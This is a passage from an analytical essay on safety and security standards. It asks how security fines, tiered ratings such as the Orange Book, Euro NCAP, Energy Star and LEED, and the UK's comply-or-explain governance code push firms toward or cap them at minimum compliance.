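The same article puts the average fine under Article 32 up to August 2020 at €5,600 for small companies, €77,000 for medium ones and €9 million for large ones, or €1.1 million without two extreme cases. Compared with the costs, these fines are a weak deterrent. Even if the small organisation had already paid the €14,200, avoiding fines would justify the yearly €2,000 only if its chance of a fine were above 36% a year (2,000 ÷ 5,600). The true chance is far lower. According to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, cited in Poland Insight's *Poland’s Data Protection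 Authority Fines Organizations Nearly PLN 64.5m in 2025*, European regulators received about 443 breach reports a day in the year to January 2026, or more than 160,000 in all. Even if they imposed 1,000 security fines a year, many times the early rate, fewer than one report in 160 would lead to a fine.

The comparison is rough. The costs cover three requirements and the fines cover all of Article 32, so full compliance would cost more. A breach also brings ransom demands, lost customers and repair work, and since the Bulgarian case a firm may owe compensation to people who merely fear misuse of their data. These losses are probably a better reason than the fines to buy good security, but they would exist without Article 32.

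### TeleTrusT's scores

The German IT security association TeleTrusT publishes a guideline on the state of the art, which it first wrote after the German law of 2015 and has revised several times. TeleTrusT rates each measure on how widely experts recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. The two scores place the measure on a chart with three zones, which correspond to the three Kalkar levels. The state of the art is the middle zone, between science and research, where a new method that few people know scores low on both scales, and the generally accepted rules, where a method that nearly everybody uses scores high on both.

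A measure can score too high for the middle zone. A login code sent by text message, for example, might once have been in that zone and left it simply because everyone adopted it. This makes the guideline better suited to changing technology than a plain list of approved products. But neither scale directly measures how much protection a method gives, so a mediocre method can score the same as an excellent one if both are popular. Recognition also takes time, so a measure will tend to reach the middle zone only some time after the best firms have adopted it.

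Selzer and colleagues show how such lists enter the law. They were unsure which measures counted as state of the art, so they took theirs from recommendations by ENISA and TeleTrusT and warned that the result was not exhaustive. A firm's lawyer or auditor will probably do the same but give the warning less weight. Regulators encourage this practice. In the cases of deliberate attack, Marjanov and colleagues found that regulators sometimes declined to suggest particular measures and referred firms to accepted industry standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security.

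Whether a list becomes a ceiling depends mostly on how much legal protection a firm gets by following it. Britain's noise code of 1972 became a ceiling because the courts let the average employer rely on it. TeleTrusT's guideline gives no such protection, and a firm that follows it still has to prove its case if a customer sues. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves some of the thinking to each firm by requiring it to analyse its own risks. German industry standards confirmed by a federal office give firms more legal protection, so they are at greater risk of becoming ceilings.

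### The vagueness objection

Critics say that a firm cannot obey a rule if nobody will say in advance what it requires. Selzer and colleagues describe organisations that do not know which measures to choose but face penalties if they choose wrongly. Marjanov and colleagues cite interviews with 12 practitioners. Those at larger, technically advanced companies found the GDPR flexible and compliance achievable, while those at smaller companies found its demands unclear. An open rule therefore favours firms that can afford lawyers. After an attack, a regulator can always name a measure that would have stopped it.

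The Kalkar judges replied that a precise rule would be worse for safety because it would be out of date. The uncertainty also has limits. Firms don't need a definition of the state of the art to know that they should not store passwords in plain text, and most published cases involve similarly obvious failures. Under C-340/21, a breach alone does not prove that a firm's security measures were inadequate, which protects firms from being judged purely in hindsight.

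Vagueness may even help keep a standard from becoming a ceiling, because a firm that doesn't know exactly what level is required cannot stop exactly there. Firm A from the earlier two-firm example shows when this happens. It earned 8 at its preferred level of 4 and 6 at level 6, so any expected fine above 2 made it meet a known standard of 6. It would earn 7.5 at level 5 and only 3.5 at level 7. Suppose the regulator might demand 5, 6 or 7, each with a probability of one third. The firm would then fail two times in three at level 5, one time in three at level 6, and never at level 7.

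| Expected fine for falling short | Firm A's choice if the required level is 6 | Firm A's choice if it may be 5, 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 7 |

With a fine of 9, level 7 earns a certain 3.5, while level 6 earns 6 less an expected fine of 3, or 3, so the firm chooses level 7 and does more than a clear rule would have required. With a fine of 3, level 5 earns 7.5 less an expected fine of 2, or 5.5, while level 6 earns 5, so the firm chooses level 5 and does less than a clear rule would have required. A vague duty thus makes firms more cautious as the fine for falling short rises.

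Judging by the figures for European fines, most small firms are nearer the first row of the table than the last. A bank or hospital group that would lose its customers' trust may be nearer the last. Clearer guidance would help small firms more than it would hurt large ones, provided that it set out the minimum small firms need and left open that more could be expected of them.

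## Tiers and star ratings, 1983 to 2026

A vague duty pushes a firm past the minimum only if the firm fears the fine. A tiered scheme instead offers a reward: it sets several levels, and a firm that reaches a higher one gets a better grade to show its customers.

Hotel stars are tiers of achievement, because a hotel earns another star by offering more. Laboratory safety levels are tiers of hazard, so a laboratory that studies the Ebola virus has to follow stricter rules than one that studies baker's yeast, but it isn't rewarded for being in the stricter group. AI developers' own safety tiers, introduced since 2023, are mostly tiers of hazard. Tiers of hazard can match protection to danger, but only tiers of achievement give a firm a reason to do more than its situation requires.

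### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating how well a computer keeps secrets from users who are not allowed to see everything on it. Computer specialists called it the Orange Book, after its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a military standard two years later. It had four divisions, from D up to A, and A was for systems with the best assurance available (Federation of American Scientists, *The Rainbow Books*). The department split C and B further, which made seven classes.

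| Class | What the system needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing, because it had failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users can decide who else may read their files |
| C2 | Each person logs in individually, and the system records who did what |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels even against a file's owner |
| B2 | The designers follow a formal security model and search for hidden channels through which data could leak |
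| B3 | The part that enforces security is small enough to test and analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a mathematical check of the design and secure delivery to the customer |

Government staff often took years to evaluate a product. A good class helped a maker sell to the government. In 1987 a federal policy gave agencies five years to bring shared systems with sensitive data up to C2, and "C2 by '92" became a slogan. Microsoft's Windows NT earned C2 in 1995, in a version without a network connection. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, built a system designed for A1 and tested it with customers, but cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales. Few buyers outside the military would pay for the better security of the upper classes, so C2 was in effect a ceiling for ordinary commercial systems.

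The Orange Book also became outdated. It dealt mainly with large central computers and with secrecy, although a bank, for instance, cares at least as much about whether anyone has altered its records. A 1991 National Academies report on computer security concluded that the book was "only an interim stage".

### Why American evaluators dropped the numbers

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which separated what a product does from how carefully someone has checked it. A maker lists the product's security functions, and a laboratory checks the claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The official glossary in NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* defines a level as a set of assurance requirements at one point on a scale. A high level therefore shows that the laboratory checked the claims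 thoroughly, but the claims may be modest. A product with only one simple claim could in principle earn EAL7.

Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against a set of requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. Critics quoted in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) complained that the scheme evaluated the development process instead of the product. In the same article, a manager at the security company Symantec said evaluation did not assure customers of good work, since any software can contain vulnerabilities.

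The levels also had a ceiling, because member countries agreed to accept each other's certificates only up to EAL4. A maker that paid for EAL5 could not count on foreign governments to recognise the extra work. EAL4 became the usual top level for commercial operating systems.

The United States then gave up the numbered levels. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* dates the change to October 2009 and explains that makers had only a narrow part of a product tested, then advertised the high level without mentioning that limit. The network supplier Black Box adds that the levels made products hard to compare, and dates the end of level-based evaluations to 2013. The two dates are consistent with a gradual change. Both companies sell certified equipment, so they have an interest in praising the new system, but the weakness they describe follows from letting makers write their own claims.

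American evaluators now use protection profiles, which set out the functions and tests for one kind of product, such as a firewall. According to NIAP (2023), the government partnership that runs the American scheme, agencies write the profiles with vendors, academics and laboratories, and technical communities keep them up to date. A maker can no longer choose an easy target. But a product either meets its profile or does not, so a maker that exceeds the profile has no better grade to advertise. The standard rises only when the technical community revises the profile.

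Buyers were slow to accept this. The testing company atsec reported in *To PP or not to PP* (2012) that makers were still used to moving up from one level to the next and that their customers kept asking for higher levels. Customers may have misread what the levels meant, but they had given makers something to compete for.

### Defence contractors and their three levels

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assigns levels to companies that supply the American military. The level a contractor needs depends on the information it handles, so the tiers mostly reflect hazard. CMMC began in 2020 with five levels and now has three. Level 1 covers ordinary contract information and has 15 requirements, while Level 2 covers sensitive but unclassified information and has 110, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department.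 Level 3 adds 24 more, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

A contractor must reach the level a contract specifies before it can win that contract. A higher level lets it bid for more sensitive work, but on a Level 1 contract the extra 95 requirements of Level 2 only add cost. The department still bases the requirements on the second revision of the underlying standard, although NIST published a third in 2024.

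The department planned to phase in stricter checks. Companies began assessing themselves in November 2025, and outside assessors were to examine Level 2 contractors from November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments and began a review. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates that a small business would pay $593,800 for a certification with an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one based on self-assessment. A September memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessment requirement from existing contracts. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that compliance "doesn't equal security" and was only a check at one point in time.

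Small firms told Congress in November that the levels themselves were not the main problem. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company describes a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for and pass Level 2. He wanted the government to label sensitive information more precisely instead of lowering the requirements. A few sensitive drawings can push a whole company into the higher level. A badly drawn tier therefore wastes money protecting information that isn't sensitive, and may drive out suppliers that the military needs.

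Firms that assess their own compliance can face legal action for false claims. In November 2026 the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government while knowingly breaking its security rules. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations did not identify any particular attack or data breach. The threat of such a case gives firms a strong reason to report honestly and meet the requirements, but no reason to exceed them.

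### Five stars for a car

Euro NCAP, a car-testing body backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first crash results in February 1997. The Volvo S40 earned four stars for protecting adults five months later, after car makers had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. The Rover 100, an old design, got one star, and its maker stopped producing it before the end of the year. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars.

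The stars gave buyers a reason to reward safety beyond the legal minimum, which few could judge before. They also seem to reflect how cars perform in real crashes. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) estimates from Swedish crash records that the risk of death was about 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The margin of error was wide, and newer cars may differ in ways the stars do not capture.

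Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), in force since January 2026, a car gets a score out of 100 in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and help after a crash. Its weakest area normally decides the stars, which limits how far a maker can offset a bad result in one area with a very good one in another. Five stars will eventually require 80 points in every area, but the thresholds for safe driving and crash avoidance start lower and rise until 2028. A car may also cover a shortfall in one of the first three areas with up to five surplus points from a neighbouring one.

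A hypothetical car might score 68 for safe driving, 82 for crash avoidance, 91 for crash protection and 85 for help after a crash.

| Year of test | Points needed for five stars, in the same order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60, 70, 80, 80 | Five stars |
| 2027 | 70, 80, 80, 80 | Five stars, using 2 surplus points from crash avoidance |
| 2028 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | Four stars |

The same car loses a star without changing. To regain it, the maker has to improve the car's weakest area, safe driving. The 11 points by which the car beats the crash protection threshold count only toward its weighted average of 84, which Euro NCAP uses to pick the best cars of the year.

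Two smaller rules keep makers from earning stars too easily. Safety equipment generally earns points only if it is standard or common enough in the cars people buy. And if a test shows a severe result for any part of the body, the car gets four stars at most, however good its totals are. Scores round down, so 79.9 points in one area counts as 79.

Under Euro NCAP's protocol, vehicle controls earn only 5 of the 100 points for safe driving, so on points alone a maker could put everything on a touchscreen and still get five stars. Advocates sometimes overstate what the top rating requires. For example, *Euro NCAP*, from the Brussels road-safety group ETSC, says that makers must provide physical controls for functions such as indicators and wipers to earn that rating.

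Euro NCAP can raise its thresholds without approval from any parliament, and car makers cannot challenge the change in court as easily as they can challenge a law. It reviews its tests every few years and usually makes each star harder to earn, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. The 2026 scheme replaced one introduced in 2009, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, though Euro NCAP had already tightened parts of the older scheme. A rating usually stays valid for six or seven years, so two cars in the same showroom can both display five stars after passing quite different tests.

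### The label that ran out of letters

A rating becomes less useful if its scale isn't reset as products improve, as happened with the European Union's energy label. From 1995 new refrigerators carried a grade from A, the most efficient, to G. Makers improved their models until an A gave buyers little information. Instead of making A harder to earn, the EU added A+ and A++ for refrigerators in 2004, and a new directive allowed A+++ from 2010.

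Separate rules meanwhile banned the least efficient models, and by July 2012 a new refrigerator had to reach at least A+ to go on sale. The label still showed seven classes, from A+++ down to D, although new models could fill only the top three. A buyer could therefore think A+ was an excellent grade when it was the lowest a new model could legally have.

Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, asked German consumers to choose between televisions with different labels. Those who saw the extended scale gave less weight to energy efficiency, compared with price, than those who saw A to G. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect in shops may be smaller, but the result is plausible because the difference between A+ and A+++ looks less important than that between A and C.

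In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. The law requires the Commission to set the scale so that class A starts empty and most models are not expected to reach it for at least ten years. An A+++ refrigerator could become a B or C, which gave its maker a higher class to aim for. The Commission must consider a new reset once 30% of the products sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B, if it expects technology to keep improving. This trigger is the best part of the design because it depends on what people buy, not on officials noticing that the label has stopped working.

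### Why products cluster just above a threshold

The US Gas Guzzler Tax has tiers that make it easy for a carmaker to calculate whether improving a car's fuel economy is worthwhile. Passenger cars that average at least 22.5 miles per gallon are not taxed. The tax is $1,000 for cars that average at least 21.5 but less than 22.5, and it rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient.

Suppose each additional tenth of a mile per gallon costs a maker $280 per car, whatever the car's starting point. Over 150,000 miles, a tenth saves the driver about 30 gallons, so buyers will pay about $100 extra for it. The maker therefore loses $180 on each tenth, and without the tax no maker would add it. With it, the maker compares that loss with $1,000 in tax.

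| Starting point | Tenths needed to reach 22.5 | Net cost | Tax avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 | 1 | $180 | $1,000 | Improve to 22.5 |
| 22.0 | 5 | $900 | $1,000 | Improve to 22.5 |
| 21.9 | 6 | $1,080 | $1,000 | Leave it alone |
| 22.5 | 0 | $180 for the next tenth | $0 | Leave it alone |

Every car that starts between 22.0 and 22.4 mpg ends up at exactly 22.5. Its maker stops there because the next tenth would cost as much as the last one and avoid no tax. Cars at 21.9 stay where they are, which leaves a gap below the threshold. The improvement costs more than $9 for each gallon of fuel saved.

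Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, looked for this pattern in real cars. The tax depends on thresholds, and so do the official fuel-economy labels, because they show ratings rounded to a whole number. A car at 22.4 is labelled 22 and one at 22.5 is labelled 23. If makers ignored the thresholds, every digit after the decimal point should be about equally common. Instead, Sallee and Slemrod found more cars than expected just above the thresholds and fewer just below. This is strong evidence that makers adjusted fuel economy to qualify for better treatment, because there is no engineering reason for 22.5 to be more common than 22.4. It does not show how much fuel economy would have improved under a different scheme.

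Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, has only one threshold, and refrigerators cluster at it too. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, collected official data on the models sold in the United States from 2003 to 2011. He measured how much less electricity each model used than the legal maximum for its size and type. To earn the label, a model had to use at least 10% less until 2004, then 15%, and 20% from 2008.

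Most models either just met the legal minimum or just met the Energy Star threshold. Each maker tended to sell both kinds, so differences between firms did not explain the pattern. When EPA announced a stricter threshold, usually a year ahead, makers brought out models that met it within that year and later dropped those that had lost the label. Over time, the group at the legal minimum shrank and the group at the Energy Star threshold grew. Few models did better than the label required, except when a new threshold was on the way.

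In Houde's explanation, some shoppers compare running costs on EnergyGuide, a separate label that the law requires on every model. Others look only for the star and will pay more for it than the electricity it saves them is worth, and others ignore energy altogether. Certified refrigerators cost about 1% to 6% more, and a model that uses 30% less electricity gets the same star as one that uses 20% less. Houde also mentions that makers may hold back better technology so that the agency will set a milder threshold, a version of the ratchet effect, but his data do not settle whether they do.

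Checking also mattered. Until 2010 makers mostly certified their own products by sending in a list. That year investigators from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, obtained the label for fictitious products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The Environmental Protection Agency then introduced independent testing, over manufacturers' objections. Accurate measurement matters more for a threshold that many firms meet exactly than for other standards, because a small error or lie is enough to cross it.

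### A study of green buildings

LEED, the US Green Building Council's certificate for green buildings, has four levels. A building earns points for features such as efficient lighting or water-saving taps. The versions that researchers have studied most required 26 points for Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, compared how many buildings fell on each side of these thresholds. Pearson (2014), in *Data Show Plaque Thresholds Push LEED Projects Higher*, gives the example of a building with 38 points, which is Silver, and one with 39, which is Gold, though the two perform about equally well. Far more buildings scored just above a threshold than would be expected if owners cared only about lower bills and healthier rooms, because the number of buildings should then change smoothly from one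 score to the next. The researchers concluded that owners upgrade buildings to reach the next plaque because it has marketing value. Non-profit organisations built greener buildings than companies did and seemed to care more about the plaque.

The LEED study is the best evidence that tiers pull products upwards, since buildings moved from just below a threshold to just above it. But it doesn't rule out that tiers also hold some buildings back. A Gold building with 39 points might have reached only 37 without the scheme, or it might have reached 43 if the owner had not stopped once Gold was secure. Both cases would add to the cluster just above the threshold. The gap just below the threshold suggests that at least some buildings came up from there, but a few owners who stopped early would be hard to detect, because their buildings would otherwise have been spread thinly over many higher scores.

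### Would a finer score be better?

A continuous score would remove the threshold at which makers stop improving their cars. In the car example, the government could replace the stepped tax with a charge of $100 for each tenth below 22.5 and a rebate of $100 for each tenth above it. Each tenth would then bring the maker $200, half from buyers and half from the government. If a tenth cost $280, no car would improve, including those that had moved up to 22.5 under the stepped tax. If a tenth cost $150, every car would improve and would continue past 22.5 until the next tenth cost more than $200. A continuous score spreads the reward over every step, including those beyond the threshold, so it may not cover an expensive last step that a reward concentrated at the threshold would.

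Publishing a finer score is not enough if buyers ignore it. EnergyGuide gives a running cost for every refrigerator, but makers still clustered at the Energy Star threshold. LEED's points are finer than its plaque levels, but owners still aimed for the plaques. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that a simple certificate may help some consumers pay attention to energy use but may discourage others from reading more accurate, complicated information. Removing the star would help the second group but lose the first group's attention. Euro NCAP compromises by showing stars, publishing the scores behind them and using an average of the scores to name the best cars each year. Japan's Top Runner label, which shows percentages, is closer to a continuous score.

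### Do tiers raise the top?

Tiers can undo some of the harm a plain minimum does. In the earlier two-firm example, a standard of 6 reduced Firm B's gain from doing more, so Firm B dropped from 9 to 6. Suppose a second tier comes with a badge worth 5 to Firm B.

| Level needed for the badge | Firm B's gain at 6 | Firm B's gain with the badge | Firm B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36 | 39.5 | 7 |
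| 8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| 9 | 36 | 33.5 | 6 |

With the badge at 8, the average of the two firms rises from 6 to 7. With the badge at 9, Firm B ignores it, much as computer makers mostly ignored A1. A tier therefore works best at the highest level customers will pay for, which moves as technology gets cheaper. Firm B also stops at exactly 8, so the tier still acts as a ceiling, though a higher one than the minimum.

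There is good evidence that firms climb tiers. Car makers reached four stars within months of calling it impossible, and refrigerator makers followed each new Energy Star threshold. Competition probably helps. Houde notes earlier research finding that building owners chose higher LEED levels to stand out from rivals, and suggests that refrigerator makers may have done something similar.

Critics are right that firms tend to do only enough to meet a threshold, and Houde's *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* warns that a coarse certificate can crowd out high quality altogether. Its evidence comes mostly from one market, where many buyers pay for the label and not for the quality behind it. The objection is weaker where buyers can see and value differences in quality above the threshold, as some car buyers can.

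Grades rise for different reasons. European refrigerators earned A+++ mainly by using less electricity, so the label helped to improve the products before it stopped being informative. Under the American assurance levels, a maker could get a high number by promising little. Resetting a scale fixes the first problem, but the second requires someone other than the maker to decide what the test covers. A reset works best if firms know about it in advance. In Houde's data, makers offered many refrigerators that were better than the current label required only in the period just before a new threshold took effect.

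## Comply or explain, 1992 to 2026

Tiers reward a firm for doing more of what a scheme measures, but they give no credit for a better method that the scheme doesn't measure. A comply-or-explain code lets a firm use such a method if it publishes its reasons. This approach comes from British corporate governance codes, which cover how companies are directed and controlled. Those codes don't deal with safety, but they have the longest record of what firms do when they may openly depart from a standard.

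### The Cadbury code

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine how boards report and answer to shareholders. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies soon drew more attention to its work than he had expected. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a code of best practice for all listed companies. The code recommended, for example, that no one person hold unchecked power at the top of a company, and that every company have an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not work in the business.

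Following the code was voluntary, but the Stock Exchange planned to require every listed British company to state whether it followed the code and explain where it did not. The committee preferred this to a law because it thought statutory measures "would impose a minimum standard" and make boards more likely to follow the letter than the spirit. It also warned companies that legislation would probably come if they did not support the code. By November 1994, all but one of 631 company reports contained the statement, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's archive list *Code of Best Practice*.

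The FRC now maintains the successor, the UK Corporate Governance Code. It has broad principles, which every company must apply, and 41 more specific provisions, which work like this:

1. A provision describes good practice, for example that the chair should leave after nine years.
2. A board that has grounds to do otherwise may keep its chair for longer.
3. The company names the provision in its annual report and gives its reasons.
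4. Shareholders accept the reasons, argue with the board, vote against directors or sell their shares.

No official approves a company's reasons for not complying in advance. The accounting researcher Shrives and a co-author point out that no regulation governs what an explanation must contain, so shareholders and others have to judge it.

### Asking for more than a law could

A binding rule must be one that nearly every firm can meet, or it will put sound firms out of business or in breach. A code that lets firms depart from it can set a higher standard. In 1992 only about two thirds of the 250 largest listed companies had an audit committee, yet the Cadbury Committee recommended one for all listed companies. Smaller companies that could not yet set one up could explain why instead. Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, claimed in 2015 that comply or explain had allowed "more demanding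 standards than can be done through hard rules" (Hinks 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*).

The best evidence for his claim concerns directors' notice periods. A company that dismisses a failed director usually has to pay him for his full notice period, so long periods are expensive for shareholders. The Cadbury code accepted three-year contracts. Its 1998 successor, the Combined Code, recommended one year or less. Only 35% of large companies met this at first, but 80% did five years later. A law with the same limit would have put almost two thirds of them in breach on its first day. Pressure from investors' associations probably explains part of the change, and there is no comparison group of companies without a code.

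The code's standards have also risen when companies caught up. The 1998 version recommended that non-executives make up a third of the board. By 2004 more than 95% of large companies complied, and a stricter version took effect that year. Today at least half the board should be independent.

The code has recently gone further than the law. The government planned a law requiring boards to make a formal statement about their internal controls, such as checks against fraud, but abandoned the bill. Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) explains that Provision 29 of the code has in effect taken its place.

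But a company gains little from comply-or-explain by doing more than a provision calls for. If an audit committee must have three members and a company appoints six excellent ones, its compliance statement is the same as that of a company that appoints three. The right to depart from a provision mainly helps companies that use a different method. The Cadbury Committee hoped that boards would volunteer a fuller account of how their companies were run, but didn't require it.

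### Two explanations of one departure

The Combined Code asked each board to name a senior independent director to hear concerns that people did not want to raise with the chairman. Two companies that had not named one gave these reasons.

The aviation company BBA wrote in 1998 that three non-executive directors had joined in the previous 12 months and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one. Reuters, the news and data company, wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present".

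Shareholders can check BBA's reason against the list of directors. It is specific to BBA in that year and stops applying once the new directors have settled in, so shareholders know when to ask again. Reuters may well have had a sound reason, but its shareholders could not tell from the one it gave, because any company could have given it in any year and it contained nothing to check.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) gives companies five criteria. An explanation should describe the circumstances, give a convincing rationale for the alternative approach, consider its risks and how the board limits them, indicate whether and when the company will comply, and be clear and persuasive. BBA's two sentences meet most of these criteria but mention no risks, such as going a year without an obvious person to hear complaints about the chairman.

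### How often companies gave a real reason

Both explanations come from the best-known study of comply or explain. Its working-paper version, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), examined 245 non-financial companies from the index of Britain's 350 largest. It checked each company's annual reports from the end of 1998 to June 2004 against eight provisions, which gave 10,288 observations. It classed explanations as specific if they contained a verifiable fact about the company, and as general otherwise.

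Companies complied in 84.7% of cases, and the rate rose from 76.7% in the first reports to 91.4% in the last. They gave no reason for about 17% of the 1,576 departures, although the code required one. For most provisions, about a fifth of departures came with a specific reason. The share was over 40% for the senior independent director and 14% for nomination committees. The other explanations were general phrases, such as Rentokil's statement that long contracts were in the company's best interests.

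These figures favour the companies because the researchers checked only whether a reason was specific, not whether it made business sense. They also found that a company tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until it complied. The published article, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), *Corporate governance in the UK*, kept the main finding of rising compliance and frequent standard explanations, and also discussed problems of monitoring and enforcement.

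In the working paper, shares in companies that complied did not do significantly better than shares in those that departed. Among companies that departed, however, returns differed significantly with the quality of the explanation. This does not prove that explaining well improves performance, since a competent board may do both. But the quality of explanations could still have helped shareholders choose investments, so it is odd that they seemed indifferent to it.

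Other European countries have not done better. The blog post *Comply or explain depends on* (2011) reports a 2009 study in which RiskMetrics, a firm that advised investors on how to vote, found 39% of 1,141 explanations from across the European Union sufficiently informative. Companies in Britain, France, Sweden and the Netherlands were among the best, and those in Denmark, Hungary, Portugal and Spain were the worst. German law does more to deter false statements. Listed companies there have had to publish a similar declaration since 2002, and in 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that shareholders can challenge the vote approving the directors' conduct if the declaration was wrong on an important point. But a German company faces little legal risk if the reason it publishes is true but uninformative.

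### The FRC's annual reviews

Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen companies that follow the code. The figures up to 2025 come from its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), and the latest come from its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

| Year of review | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
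|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting at least one departure, out of 100 | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 | 39 |

Part of the fall up to 2025 probably came from one provision, which asks companies to bring directors' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. Many companies used to depart from it, but only three did in 2025. The rise of 14 companies in 2026 is harder to interpret, because two random samples of 100 can differ by about 13 through chance alone. *Corporate Law Update* (2026), from the London law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the FRC considers 39 broadly consistent with a long-term pattern of around one third, although the FRC's counts have ranged from 25 to 73 within five years.

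All these figures leave out departures that companies did not admit. The FRC says it found several companies that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from a provision.

The FRC has also published little on how many explanations are good. In 2025 it praised many of them, and in 2026 it called their quality inconsistent. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton rates explanations in *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places*. It rated those of 29% of the companies that departed in 2025 as competent or better, the same share as a year earlier. Its method differs from that of Arcot and colleagues, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but good explanations are still a minority after 20 years.

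### Complying to be left alone

For a long time the FRC treated a high rate of compliance as success. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) argued that formal regulation would raise compliance by only four percentage points, which could hardly justify the cost. By 2026 the FRC worried that some people had turned the code into a compliance exercise "from which companies feel they cannot depart". If so, the provisions have become a ceiling for companies that might have found something better.

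*From principles to prosperity*, an article for the Institute of Directors by a former manager at Standard Life Investments, questions why any company would now choose to explain rather than comply. He once strongly supported comply or explain. Today, he writes, large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot discuss each one's board, so a company that departs from any provision risks the "wrath" of shareholders and the media.

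An invented example shows how much depends on the people who read the explanations. Two companies each want to combine the jobs of chair and chief executive, and each board values this at £300,000. The first has a good reason, because it is in the middle of a rescue that only one person understands. The second's only reason is that its chief executive would enjoy the title. A shareholder revolt would cost either board the equivalent of £1 million.

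| What shareholders do | Chance of a revolt | Company with a good reason | Company with a bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all departures | 5% for both | Departs | Departs |
| Oppose all departures | 50% for both | Complies | Complies |
| Read the reasons | 5% if good, 50% if bad | Departs | Complies |

The expected cost is £50,000 at 5%, well below £300,000, and £500,000 at 50%. If nobody reads the reasons, the provision is not even a floor. If shareholders work from a checklist, it is both a floor and a ceiling, as a binding rule would be. The code stops the second company and leaves the first alone only in the last row.

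British companies seem to have faced both shareholders who did not care about their reasons for departing from the code, as Arcot and colleagues found, and investors who react to any departure, as the Institute of Directors complains. The same fund may do both if its staff don't read the explanations and its voting software flags every departure. For example, the Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, issued guidance in 2026 on online shareholder meetings. Its voting service will put its "red top" warning on any listed company that lacks the recommended safeguards, according to Travers Smith's *Quarterly Listed Company Update* (2026).

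### Better reports or better readers

Defenders of comply or explain have mostly tried to improve the explanations. The five criteria of 2026 are sensible, and both investors and companies can use them. But the FRC published a paper on the same question in 2012, and Grant Thornton's figures suggest that advice to companies does not change much while empty reasons have no consequences.

The FRC now also urges shareholders, and the proxy advisers who recommend how they should vote, to allow for well-explained departures in their voting policies. It runs a separate Stewardship Code for investors who manage other people's money. Its first review under the revised version, in November 2026, found that reports had become 20% shorter (FRC 2026). Shorter reports may save time, but their length does not show whether fund managers read companies' explanations.

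Another answer is to have regulators decide whether an explanation is adequate, as the European Commission once suggested. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, objected in *To Comply or Not to Comply* (2012) that this would lead to more prescriptive rules and weaken shareholders' rights. The objection is reasonable for corporate governance, where the shareholders' own money is at stake and they can judge a company's chair about as well as an official can. It would be weak for a safety code. Shareholders in a chemical plant may accept a departure that saves money and puts the neighbours at risk, and few of them could judge an engineer's reasons anyway. A regulator with inspectors, like the one that examines safety cases for North Sea platforms, would be a better judge.

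Readers of an explanation also need a way to act on it. Shareholders can vote directors out, but that is a drastic response to one weak explanation, so milder votes matter. In September 2026 the British government proposed abolishing the yearly advisory vote on directors' pay reports, to reduce the burden on companies. The RiskMetrics study found that explanations about pay were the least informative.

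### Departing and doing the equivalent

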